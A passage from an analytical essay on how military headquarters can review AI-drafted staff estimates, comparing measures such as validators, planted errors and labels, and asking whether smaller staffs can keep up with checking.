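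A label also becomes less useful as more drafts carry it. If a model helps with 95 percent of a section's estimates, the label hardly distinguishes one from another. A note such as "model-drafted; stock confirmed at 0500; nobody has checked the consumption rate" would be more useful. It takes ten seconds longer to write and shows the chief where to look. System logs can support such a note by showing which file the rate came from, but someone still has to read the title of the table.

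Here is how the measures would have worked on the 72-hour estimate:

| Measure | Would it have caught the road-march rate? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing inaccurate estimates | Only if it made the officer open the table | Tested on accountability in general, with mixed results |
| Scoring estimates against results | Yes, if earlier exercises included attacks | Tested on forecasters |
| Named validator | Yes, if the validator knows logistics and can open the table | Proposed after one rotation |
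| Ban on AI-written commander's intent | No | Used in one rotation, without a comparison |
| Framing the problem first | Probably | Proposed from experience; related experiments are encouraging |
| Spoken defence | Yes, if someone asks what the rate is for | Proposal with indirect support |
| Checking by cost of error | Yes, because the rate comes first | Proposal with indirect support |
| Planted errors | Not on the day, but they could expose the weakness earlier | Tested in other fields |
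| Second model | Probably, if it can read both tables | Related experiments are mixed |
| Label | Only if it names the unchecked rate | Indirect and mixed |

### Would a smaller staff review better?

All of these measures take officers' time, so they depend on how a headquarters uses the labor that drafting tools save. Richards and Arrington propose cutting the staff who produce information and keeping the staff who answer for it. They expect most of the cuts to fall on work such as combining intelligence reports and maintaining running estimates. The remaining officers would have more expertise on average. A smaller headquarters could also disperse more easily and give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to detect.

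Review is the right part of staff work to protect if a headquarters has to shrink, but this is difficult because the people who produce an estimate also check it as they go. If the headquarters cuts the captain who would have looked up the consumption rate and keeps the section chief, the same number of people answer for the estimate, but the chief has more to check.

Reviewers could quickly receive more drafts than they have time to check. Suppose a section has two officers who each have five hours a day for review, and it receives five drafts a day that each take two hours to check. The officers have just enough time to check them all. If the headquarters asks for ten drafts a day because the model is fast, the same two officers can check only half.

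Officers learn how much fuel a brigade uses in an attack partly by preparing fuel estimates. Canter warns that too much automation will weaken the staff's critical thinking. A headquarters that stops training captains to prepare these estimates may eventually lack section chiefs who can recognize a bad fuel consumption rate.

Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon make one headquarters a testbed for different staff designs. A pilot that measured how fast the smaller staff produces estimates would almost certainly make that staff look good. A better pilot would give the old and new staffs the same missions, plant the same errors in their drafts, and count how many reached the commander. It should also repeat the comparison with the network down and a section chief missing, because Richards and Arrington expect a small staff to cope worst with those losses.
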